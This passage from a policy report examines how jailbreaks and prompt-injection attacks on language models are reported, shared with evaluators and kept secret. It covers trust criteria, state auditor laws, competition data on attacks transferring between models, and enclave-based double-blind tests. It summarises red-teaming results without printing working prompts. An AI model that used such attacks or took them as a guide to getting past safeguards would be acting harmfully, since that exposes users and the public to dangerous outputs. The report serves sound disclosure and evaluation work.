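This would remove several faults of the present system. A finder would no longer have to choose which company to tell, and a developer couldn't quietly grade a serious jailbreak as minor. The published fix times would be more informative than anything now available about the bounties or the Forum. But the organisation would depend on developers for money while exposing their failures, and the proposal leaves open what would happen if a developer stopped paying or refused to join.

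Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal also does little for evaluators. Developers would get the attack so they could fix the vulnerability, governments would get a warning, and outside specialists would check the answers. The proposal doesn't include a step for giving the organisation's accumulated jailbreaks to independent testers, although the organisation would be well placed to share them because it would already hold attacks on many models and run identity checks.

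Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI in July 2026 as an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. They describe it as a first step. CERT/CC can bring in outside experts before publication, so some evaluators could get an attack this way. But the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline for publication could put pressure on developers that don't respond, though its notices would have to leave out the working prompts to keep the attacks private.

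### Who receives the attacks

In the table, an independent evaluator is one outside both government and the developers.

| Channel | Affected developer | Other developers | Government institutes | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties | Yes | Only if the company shares it | Only if the company shares it | Only if the company shares it |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Yes | Yes, if the finder reports it to them | No set route before publication | No set route before publication |
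| Feedback buttons and safety email addresses | Yes, if somebody reads the report | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, if it is a member | Members only | No | No |
| AISI and CAISI testing | Yes | Not stated | Yes, for attacks they develop | No |
| Gold Eagle | No stated role for jailbreaks | No stated role | No stated role | No stated role |
| Release on request, as with *ADVERSA* | If the author agrees | If the author agrees | If the author agrees | If the author agrees |
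| 0DIN | Public summary; other recipients not listed | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary |
| FLARE-AI through CERT/CC | Yes, if it takes part | Yes, if affected and taking part | If CERT/CC includes them | If CERT/CC includes them |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Yes | Yes, if affected | Yes, where relevant | Only specialists who help with grading |

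## Deciding who counts as a trusted evaluator

Someone has to decide whether an independent evaluator can be trusted before that evaluator receives an attack privately. MLCommons, for example, reserves the attacks behind its jailbreak benchmark for "authorized auditors" and "trusted researchers", but Maple and colleagues set out this policy without explaining how anyone becomes either. The decision is difficult partly because "trusted" can mean four different things, and many applicants qualify in one sense but not in another.

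### Four meanings of trust

- Competence means that the evaluator can run the attack properly, adapt it to a new defence, and report the number of tries, the request list and the judge.
- Security means that it can protect the attack from thieves and from its own careless staff.
- Good intent means that its people are unlikely to misuse the attack or sell it.
- Independence means that it has no stake in whether the developer's safeguards pass.

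A developer's own testing team may be skilled, secure and honest, but it isn't independent, so outsiders have reason to doubt a good result for its employer's model. A hobbyist who breaks chatbots may be skilled and independent but keep the attack on a shared family laptop. A large accounting firm knows how to guard clients' secrets but may never have jailbroken a model. Good intent is the hardest quality to check in advance. Hangzhou DPTech passed Microsoft's admission process for early warnings about software flaws and then broke its non-disclosure agreement.

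The four kinds of failure also do different damage. An incompetent or biased evaluator makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, which a second evaluator can correct. A careless or malicious one lets the attack out, which can't be undone. The finder of a dangerous attack should therefore be strictest about evaluators' security and intent. Competence and independence matter more if the attack is a minor variant of a public technique, because a leak would do little harm.

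### Who decides

When no institution decides who counts as a trusted evaluator, the people who found the attack do, as with *ADVERSA*'s offer of material on request. Most have little time to investigate strangers, so they tend to trust people they already know. They may then give the attack to a friend with poor security and refuse it to an unknown group with good security. The team that studied AI-designed proteins had a better rule, which was to tell people who could have repeated the work within hours anyway. But that rule only helps when an attack is easy to rebuild, because almost nobody would qualify if the attack took a specialist team three months.

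A developer knows which testers have sent it useful reports, and it has a strong reason to prevent leaks of attacks on its own model. But it also has a reason to avoid testers who might embarrass it. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who joins their biology bounties. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments (2025) says member firms use them "where appropriate", which leaves each firm to decide when that is. Developers will probably include too few outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the grade partly reflects "little external input".

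Governments can check criminal records and issue security clearances, which a finder can't do. But the public is more likely to blame officials for a leak than for a test that never happened, so officials will tend to refuse too many people, especially foreigners. Some legislators want to give the US government this role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft from June under which CAISI would license the organisations that audit large developers, and could suspend or revoke their licences. A government may want a good attack for its own intelligence services, which is a reason not to give it the only copy.

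A consortium needs its members to accept its results, and it is likely to treat membership as a sign of trustworthiness. Maple and colleagues report that, under MLCommons' controlled access to its material so far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Such a review is useful, but it isn't clearly independent. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, and these companies also make models that a benchmark might test.

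An accreditation body has to apply the same rules to everyone and may depend on fees from the evaluators it approves, so it tends to check what applicants can document, such as certificates and written procedures. Skill at breaking models is harder to document. An accreditor today also has few agreed standards to test applicants against. In a letter opposing an early version of California's auditor bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and resources, though they had an interest in saying this because they represent companies that could face audits.

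Splitting the decision among several parties would avoid some of these errors. Researchers who build attacks could judge an applicant's competence, a security firm could inspect its computers, and a body with legal powers could vet its staff. Published financial accounts could show who funds the applicant. The person who found the attack would then only have to decide how strict to be on each point for that attack.

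### Official and proposed criteria

Most of the official criteria are for auditors, who check whether a developer follows the law and may never run an attack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois act of July 2026 as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits start in January 2028, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

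California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of them, and SB 813 creates a category of specially designated auditors called independent verification organisations. In June, Anthropic had proposed its own rules for independent evaluators as part of a wider plan for regulating AI. The table sets out what the laws and the proposal require. Its sources are Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the texts of the Californian laws in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the California committee's account of Anthropic's proposal.

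| | Status | Competence | Security | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Appropriate expertise | Nothing in Cooley's summary | No conflicts of the kinds specified |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from January 2029 | Audit staff must have the necessary skills between them | No storage rule | No interest that would impair objectivity; reasonable fees allowed |
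| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Enough technical expertise | Cybersecurity lapses can count towards suspension | Fees cannot depend on the result |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not law | Qualified evaluators; standards still to come | No copying, keeping or disclosing of confidential information | No financial interest in the developer |

None of these involves checking whether an evaluator's staff might misuse an attack. AB 1405 lets anyone report a registered auditor's misconduct, and SB 813 allows suspension for doubtful integrity, but both provisions apply mainly after something has gone wrong.

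Registration under AB 1405 is weak evidence of competence because the law doesn't provide for any test of the applicant's skill. An applicant supplies its business details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that explains any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. California then publishes these details with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet the law's competence and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which developed around other kinds of work.

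The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor can't audit its own work, and nobody on the audit can negotiate for a job with the developer until it ends. A firm also can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but under the final version an auditor who hopes for a job can apply as soon as the report is finished.

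AB 1405 could make storing attack tools riskier. Auditors have to keep, for at least 10 years, any documentation needed to show the basis of their results. If a jailbreak is part of that basis, an auditor that uses one in 2029 may have to keep it until 2039, and the law has no rule on how to store it. Earlier versions barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the final text has no such clause. The state agency in charge can adopt further standards of professional conduct, which could include rules on storage.

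Anthropic's proposal would instead require evaluators to promise not to keep confidential information. Its examples are matters of national security and developers' secrets, such as a model's architecture, cost and size. It doesn't discuss attacks that an outside finder has lent to the evaluator. The promise could also conflict with AB 1405, because an evaluator might have to keep evidence for California that it had promised the developer not to keep. Apart from confidential information, evaluators would be largely free to publish what they want, including criticism of the developer.

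An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, exempted auditors' working papers held by state officials from public-records requests. This exemption would matter if those papers included an attack, because freedom-of-information law was one of the obstacles to restricting the H5N1 methods. It doesn't affect how the auditor stores its own copy.

These laws may not cover many people who test safeguards. AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures how often a jailbreak works would probably not have to register. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation. The Illinois act requires developers' safety frameworks to provide for third-party evaluators, but Cooley's summary lists qualifications only for auditors.

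The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, is closer to what a finder needs. It calls for evaluators who test models to have suitable information security and expertise in the risk they are testing. But this general security requirement doesn't specify who can open an attack file or whether the evaluator has to delete it afterwards.

Government institutes are working on guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, has issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. According to notes published by the UK AI Security Institute, participants in a discussion on evaluation left open how much evaluators should share. They recognised that openness about methods can help others reproduce dangerous capabilities.

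### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work within a developer. These testers could learn much that they couldn't from outside, for instance by questioning the engineers who built a safeguard. Embedding can also improve security, because attacks built on the developer's computers never have to leave them.

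Attacks that an embedded evaluator receives from outside are harder to keep from the developer. If the evaluator runs them on the developer's systems, the developer can record the prompts and train against them. Sharing attacks with an embedded evaluator is therefore useful when the developer needs to defend against them, but risky when other evaluators want to keep using them as a test.

Independence is the other difficulty, since an embedded evaluator relies on the developer for access and works alongside the people whose safeguards it judges. The right to publish would help. Under Anthropic's June proposal, an independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement with its main claims. If embedded evaluators had the same right, readers would have some way to tell whether they were still independent.

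### Three applicants

Suppose a finder has the jailbreak from the earlier severity example, which took a specialist team three months to build and gets the model to give near-expert help with hacking. Three applicants want to use it to test the model's next version.

| | University group | Commercial testing firm | Foreign government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong: it has published four attacks | Strong: it tests models every week | Fair: two of its staff have built attacks |
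| Security | Weak: other projects share its computers | Strong: isolated machines and access records | Strong: isolated machines in a guarded building |
| Good intent | No known problem, but no checks either | Background checks on all staff | Vetted staff, but the law makes them pass flaws to another agency |
| Independence | Good, except for one student who worked on the model's safeguards last summer | Doubtful: the developer supplies 60% of its income | Good: it takes no money from developers |

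An accreditation body would probably prefer the commercial firm, which has the best paperwork. The firm meets the payment rule in SB 813 if its fees don't depend on results. Under AB 1405, reasonable fees are not a conflict by themselves, but a client that supplies 60% of a firm's income might still impair the firm's objectivity. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, argues that no evaluator should depend on a single funder. The firm clearly fails this stricter test. The finder could still give the firm a copy of the tool for testing other companies' models, but should want a second evaluator for any result on the main client's model.

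The university group needs better security before it can hold a copy. Until then, the finder could keep the attack on its own machine and let the group run tests remotely, much as Carter and Butchello recommend for biological AI tools. The student who worked on the safeguards should stay out of the project, as AB 1405 would require in a covered audit.

The institute has a legal duty to pass on flaws, so the finder should be as cautious with it as Microsoft is with partners under the same duty. The finder could withhold the attack and send the institute a general description of the weakness and the results of someone else's test. Sending anything more detailed abroad might also require an export licence.

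All three applicants can therefore contribute, but only the commercial firm would get a copy now. A plain list of approved bodies would allow only outright acceptance or rejection, and would exclude some capable people altogether.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, and in voluntary testing they usually decide which evaluators get access. They have reason to choose lenient ones. Cooley warns companies that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, so a harsh report could cost a developer far more than the audit itself. There is a precedent in anti-virus testing, where vendors liked the WildList partly because its tests were easy to pass.

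Experience with AI testing so far doesn't fully support this. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave access to government testers, who then broke their safeguards. FAR.AI works for many developers, yet it published damaging results on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only limited evidence that it would publish such results about a client, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name FAR.AI's clients, who may not include either model's developer.

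Even a developer that chooses a strict evaluator can control what the public learns if the evaluator leaves most of the reporting to the company, as AISI did. An evaluator's freedom to publish its conclusions may therefore matter as much as who chose it.

Developers can reply, correctly, that opening the process to everyone would make leaks more likely. For illustration, if each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with five recipients and about 64% with 50. Real recipients would differ a good deal in how careful they are.

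The risk of a leak depends on how many evaluators receive the tool and how careful each one is, not on who chose them. If a finder or a clearinghouse selects five evaluators with equally good security, the risk is the same as with five that the developer selects. The danger of leaks is a good reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose who is on it.

An evaluator that relies on a developer for money can still be lenient, even if someone other than the developer selects it. Anthropic's proposal suggests government funding or a common pool, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that AI companies shouldn't have seats on an evaluator's board. It also proposes that companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which could then run them on a wider range of models.

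Sharing attacks privately also makes it easier to detect a lenient evaluator. Suppose an evaluator chosen by the developer reports a success rate of 4% for an attack set, and one chosen by the finder reports 40%. If both used the same prompts, number of tries and judge, a gap that large needs an explanation, and a third evaluator with the same material can find out which figure is wrong. All of them have to test the same version of the model and its safeguards, because otherwise the developer can say it fixed the weakness between tests.

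## Who is left out and what that costs

Keeping the list of recipients short makes a leak less likely. But private channels also exclude people who have found an attack themselves and want to report it. Excluding them does little to prevent leaks, because they already have the attack.

### The people who can't get in

Researchers without an institution often lack contacts. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI also invited a vetted list of testers it already trusted to the spring campaign. Asking about affiliation doesn't bar anyone, and the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI weighs the answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience is better evidence that contacts matter, because they had to approach people on the right teams personally before developers paid attention to their findings. Gleave runs an established testing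 organisation, but someone working alone may have nobody to approach.

Students have the same problem and a shorter record to put on the form. They may also face more legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that safe harbours (promises not to take action against good-faith researchers) may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Without a company's lawyers to consult, a student may drop the project. This deterrent is plausible, but there is no count of students who gave up because of it.

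People who won't sign an NDA can't join the biology bounties. Hacker News users objected to the secrecy and to the lack of recourse for participants whose submissions the company rejects. A participant could therefore end up with no reward and no right to publish.

Academics who build defences can get old public attacks but rarely the strongest recent ones. In a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people attacked 13 models with prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes who received the results. The UK and US government institutes got everything, and partner developers got the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. Everyone else got the testing software and 95 attacks from a benchmark of 2,679. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company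 Alibaba, and none had transferred to a closed model.

Smaller and open-weight developers are outside the Frontier Model Forum's exchange unless they are members, and the competition's rules could exclude them too. The competition's targets included open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the developers it names as partners are OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The American partners could therefore have attacks on Chinese models that those models' developers have never seen.

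Researchers in some countries face a further barrier. Anthropic's terms forbid using its services in certain regions, including China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations that companies from those regions control, wherever they operate, on the grounds that the law can force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. OpenAI's bounty requires an existing ChatGPT account, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT is unavailable in China. Together, these restrictions probably keep researchers in China out of both companies' bounties, though neither is aimed at jailbreak research. Microsoft's early-warning programme takes a less restrictive approach to a similar worry, letting companies with a legal duty to report flaws join on stricter terms.

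### Who finds the strongest attacks

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, argue that independent researchers find failures, including jailbreaks, that developers' own teams miss. Longpre was also the lead author of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In arguing for wider access, the group says that good-faith researchers need legal protection and that developers should accept and coordinate outside reports of safety problems as they do reports of security flaws.

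Open competitions provide some data on who finds serious flaws. The largest described here ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour tested.

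Many people can therefore find some weakness, but the attacks that work most widely may come from very few. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of the groups each came entirely from one person, a different person each time. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

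Suppose the organisers had admitted only 46 of the 464 entrants, chosen at random. They would have had a 66% chance of missing all four of these people. Real programmes don't choose at random, and asking about experience probably improves the odds. But the results don't show whether the four were professionals or hobbyists, so it's hard to tell how well an application form would have picked them out. Other entrants might also have found the same attacks eventually.

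### Weaker tests for academic defences

The 95 public attacks are a poor test of a new defence. Since none of them carried over to a closed model, a researcher who adds a defence to Claude or GPT-5 and tests it with these attacks will measure a success rate near 0% even if the defence does nothing. The researcher could learn more by testing on Qwen, but Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies.

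Older benchmarks can mislead in a similar way, as they did for many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. But exclusion explains only part of the problem. Nasr and colleagues relied on existing attack ideas, which the defences' designers could have used too. Academics may lack labour and computing power more than ideas. One well-known automated method makes about 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a single short string. A university group that received private prompts would still have to adapt them to its own defence, and might gain more from skilled people willing to attack that defence. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to make such attacks easy by releasing their code and giving people a simple way to query the defence.

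Exclusion also leaves fewer people able to challenge a developer's claims. Outsiders can attack a product without knowing how it works, but they tend to do worse. Nasr and colleagues' automated search beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of its design and 95% with full knowledge. An outsider's failure to break secret safeguards is therefore weaker evidence that they are robust.

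### Developers outside the circle

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, and attacks that beat the best-defended models carry over most. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
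| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on weaker models |

The Claude Opus 4.5 row is based on only 44 attacks, so its figures are less certain than the others. The organisers also asked for extra filters to be turned off and let attackers see more of the conversation than they normally could, so deployed products may resist attacks better. Even so, a developer that never hears about attacks on its strongest competitor is missing the attacks most likely to work on its own model. Nobody in the competition had attacked the two added models, but the benchmark's attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% of the time on a version of Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off.

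*FLARE-AI* (2026), which audited 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found that recipients rarely pass on what they learn, so whoever finds a flaw has to tell other organisations themselves. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, and many finders will probably stop after the first.

### Finders who give up

Someone who finds a working attack still has it if a programme turns them away or they reject its terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting permanent silence. They also note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

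It is unclear how often a refusal leads finders to publish or sell their work, since people also publish to get attention or sell because a buyer pays more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearest example comes from ordinary software, where an independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They see this as a warning about vendors that make excessive legal threats or break promises to people who report in good faith. Even if few refused finders publish, one universal jailbreak could do more damage than many harmless reports could offset.

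### Why some circles should stay small

The strongest argument against wider access is that every extra recipient could leak the attack. Also, for many attacks, only one recipient is needed to fix the flaw. Telling a hundred academics about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, would hardly have sped up OpenAI's one-day repair. Wider access can also spoil a test, because developers can tune their models to known attacks. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard to prevent both this and misuse.

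This argument applies to people who want to receive attacks, but it is much weaker against people who want to report one, unless the programme also gives them secret material, such as the biology bounties' question sets.

The main objection to accepting reports from everyone is the work involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI, which welcomed bounties for jailbreaks but warned that sorting the reports could be expensive. The two agencies left open how public such programmes should be. The later Gray Swan competition gives some idea of the burden, as entrants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and about one in eight passed. Automated judges sorted these, but a report about biological weapons would probably need an expert to check whether the answers were dangerous.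 Large developers such as OpenAI and Google can afford to hire people to read reports, so cost is a much weaker excuse for them than for a small developer.

Skill is concentrated among a few entrants, which is another reason to combine open entry with restricted sharing. Organisers could let anyone compete, then invite the people behind the strongest attacks to join a small group of evaluators. They would then have evidence of ability and rely less on guesses based on affiliation and experience, though they would still need to check the winners' security and intent.

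### Partial remedies

Testing on behalf of outsiders is the remedy closest to existing practice. Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark for others on request, so an academic or a small developer can get a score without receiving the attacks. This protects the prompts best if the defence runs on Gray Swan's machines, because outsiders who host their own model can record everything sent to it. A score doesn't show why a defence failed, but the tester could add a short description of each kind of failure, which would help the defence's designers without giving them working prompts. Because the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, testers still need to confirm a good score with attacks adapted to the defence.

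With sponsored access, an established laboratory would vouch for an outsider and provide a secure place to work. Members of the linux-distros list can vouch for applicants in a similar way. Sponsorship would suit the university group in the earlier example, whose main weakness was security. It would help much less for a researcher who knows nobody in the field and would have trouble finding a sponsor.

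Fellowships could reach some of those people if anyone could apply. A funded place with an evaluator would give a student supervision, secure equipment and someone to handle the legal questions. But there would be few places, and fellows would probably still have to sign an NDA. Visa rules and security checks could also exclude applicants from countries treated as risks.

Delayed release avoids the need to judge applicants. Once developers have fixed an attack, the organisers publish it for everyone, including people who refuse NDAs and researchers in China. Dziemian and colleagues hope to collect new attacks every quarter, so each round could replace older material that is ready for publication. But an attack that no longer works on Claude may still work on an open-weight model that nobody can patch. The attacks that work on the most models are the most useful to researchers, and also the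 hardest to release safely.

None of these remedies helps someone who finds an attack but has nowhere to report it. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that accompanies the paper, is meant to let such a person send a report to every affected organisation using one form with six required fields. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that experts at CERT/CC and a related AI response team will review reports submitted to them through the tool and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected developers. That could also help developers outside the Forum. For now, FLARE-AI is a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

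Clearer safe harbours would help finders who worry about breaking usage policies. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that they could bring a larger and more varied group of people into safety research. A developer could adopt a safe harbour and accept reports from anyone now, without sharing attacks with any new recipients.

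## Setting the terms of transfer and the end of secrecy

Once a finder has chosen a recipient, the two have to agree on how much of the attack to share, what the recipient may do with it, and when the secrecy ends. How much to share comes first, because a recipient who only wants a score may not need to receive the attack.

### Six forms of transfer

A recipient can be given a description of the attack, sample outputs, the exact prompts or the attack code, each of which reveals more than the one before. A hosted service or a secure computing environment lets the recipient get results without holding a copy of the attack.

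| Form | What the recipient can do | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Look for the same weakness | Little for the owner, but the recipient has to rebuild the attack | A hint to anyone skilled enough to use it |
| Sample outputs | Judge how harmful the answers are | Someone has to remove the dangerous details | The answers themselves |
| Exact prompts | Rerun the attack and check a fix | An agreement and safe storage | Every prompt, to everyone who opens the file |
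| Attack code | Adapt the attack to new defences | The same, plus help with running it | The means to make new attacks |
| Hosted service | Get a score and perhaps a summary of the failures | The owner's staff time and computing for every test | The prompts, if the recipient hosts the model under test |
| Secure environment | Get a score | Legal work, code review and special hardware | Only the results, if the hardware and software work as intended |

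A finder can also use these forms in sequence. For example, a developer that doubts a report could see redacted outputs first and get the prompts after signing an agreement.

### Running the attack for the recipient

Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competitions, tests models for developers with Shade, an AI agent that writes injections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of AI agents doing coding or personal-assistant work and picked a point in each where a stranger could plausibly plant text. Gray Swan replayed each recording on the developer's model from that point, with an injection from Shade, and counted the attack as successful if the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. Shade's training included techniques from Gray Swan's competition platform, so a developer can benefit from the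 competition attacks without being given copies of them.

The report warns against comparing models on these results, because Shade was trained against Claude models and a recording may not suit a different model. The first problem could affect any hosted attack service, so a low score may mean either that the model is robust or that the service had little training against similar models.

Evaluators usually rely on contracts and promises not to keep logs to protect the prompts they send to a developer's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, doubt that this is enough. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of benchmark material in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) likewise argues that current ways of testing closed models protect the evaluator's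 secrets especially poorly.

### Testing in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A test in which neither side sees the other's material works like this:

1. One party rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
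2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running on it, using a secret key from its manufacture. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, along with the code each of them needs.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. A party can hide part of its code if the hidden part calls only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
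5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever party the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

In principle, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to read the material.

The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including only 71 seconds of computing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours. A later academic prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), tested Llama-3.1 in similar hardware and proposed posting the signed results in a public registry.

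On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve prompts from MLCommons that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the evaluators never saw the model's parameters.

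The paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues puts the extra computing at under 5%, though that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. The paper also admits to three gaps in the protection:

- Google judged it too much work to rebuild the model's code from open-source parts, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
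- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source.
- Google's own services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running.

Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and helped to verify the setup, so AVERI had to trust the company more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The arrangement still protected the prompts much better than sending them through Google's ordinary interface would have.

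AVERI's prompts asked about hazardous subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, but they were not attack tools. A jailbreak test would be harder to set up because the developer would have to put both the model and its classifiers in the enclave, and account monitoring would be difficult to reproduce there. Attack code that uses a second language model to write prompts would need that model inside too. The largest models also need many chips working together, while the pilot used only one. For now, enclaves suit a fixed set of prompts better than an adaptive attack. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards, which could reduce the legal work.

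### What the agreement has to settle

If the recipient is going to hold any of the material, the agreement should cover at least eight points:

- Permitted use should include testing named models, and say whether the recipient can change the attack. An evaluator that can't reword a prompt can't run an adaptive attack.
- Onward sharing should depend on the material. A developer's whole safeguards team may need the description, while two engineers may be enough for the prompts.
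- Notice to others should stay in the finder's hands. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The finder should be free to tell other affected developers and governments without asking the first developer.
- Storage terms should name the machines and people with access, and set a date for deletion. They need an exception where the law makes an auditor keep evidence, as California's may.
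- Aggregate results should be publishable without the developer's approval, including success rates, the number of tries and the model version. The developer can ask for the removal of a dangerous detail but can't veto an embarrassing number.
- Training terms should say whether the developer may use the material to improve its model or classifiers.
- The embargo needs a length in days, counted from the first report. If the count starts when the developer signs, it can gain time by arguing over the contract.
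- The agreement should list the events that end the embargo early, and say which parts of the attack each one releases.

Training on the shared prompts is the hardest point to agree on, because the developer needs to protect its users but the evaluator needs a fair test. A finder with many prompts could give the developer half for training and an evaluator the other half for testing the fix. The developer would have to keep the test prompts out of its logs, because a later training run might include them by accident.

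Many current bounty NDAs leave out the last point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast them with the older custom in software security, where an embargo lasted a few months and the finder could tell other affected parties in the meantime.

### Traffic Light Protocol labels

Security teams often mark sensitive messages with a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how far recipients can share them. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels, one of which has a stricter version. The last column of the table shows how a finder might use each label when sharing an attack.

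| Label | Who can receive the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals addressed | A demonstration for two named engineers |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Exact prompts or code |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning that business customers must act on |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A general description for safeguards teams |
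| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The published explanation |

The difference between the two AMBER labels matters a good deal when sharing attacks. A commercial testing firm that receives prompts under plain AMBER can pass them to clients who need them for protection, and those clients may include the developers it will soon test. TLP:GREEN can also let prompts spread further than the sender intended, because FIRST takes "community" to mean everyone in cybersecurity and defence unless the sender defines it.

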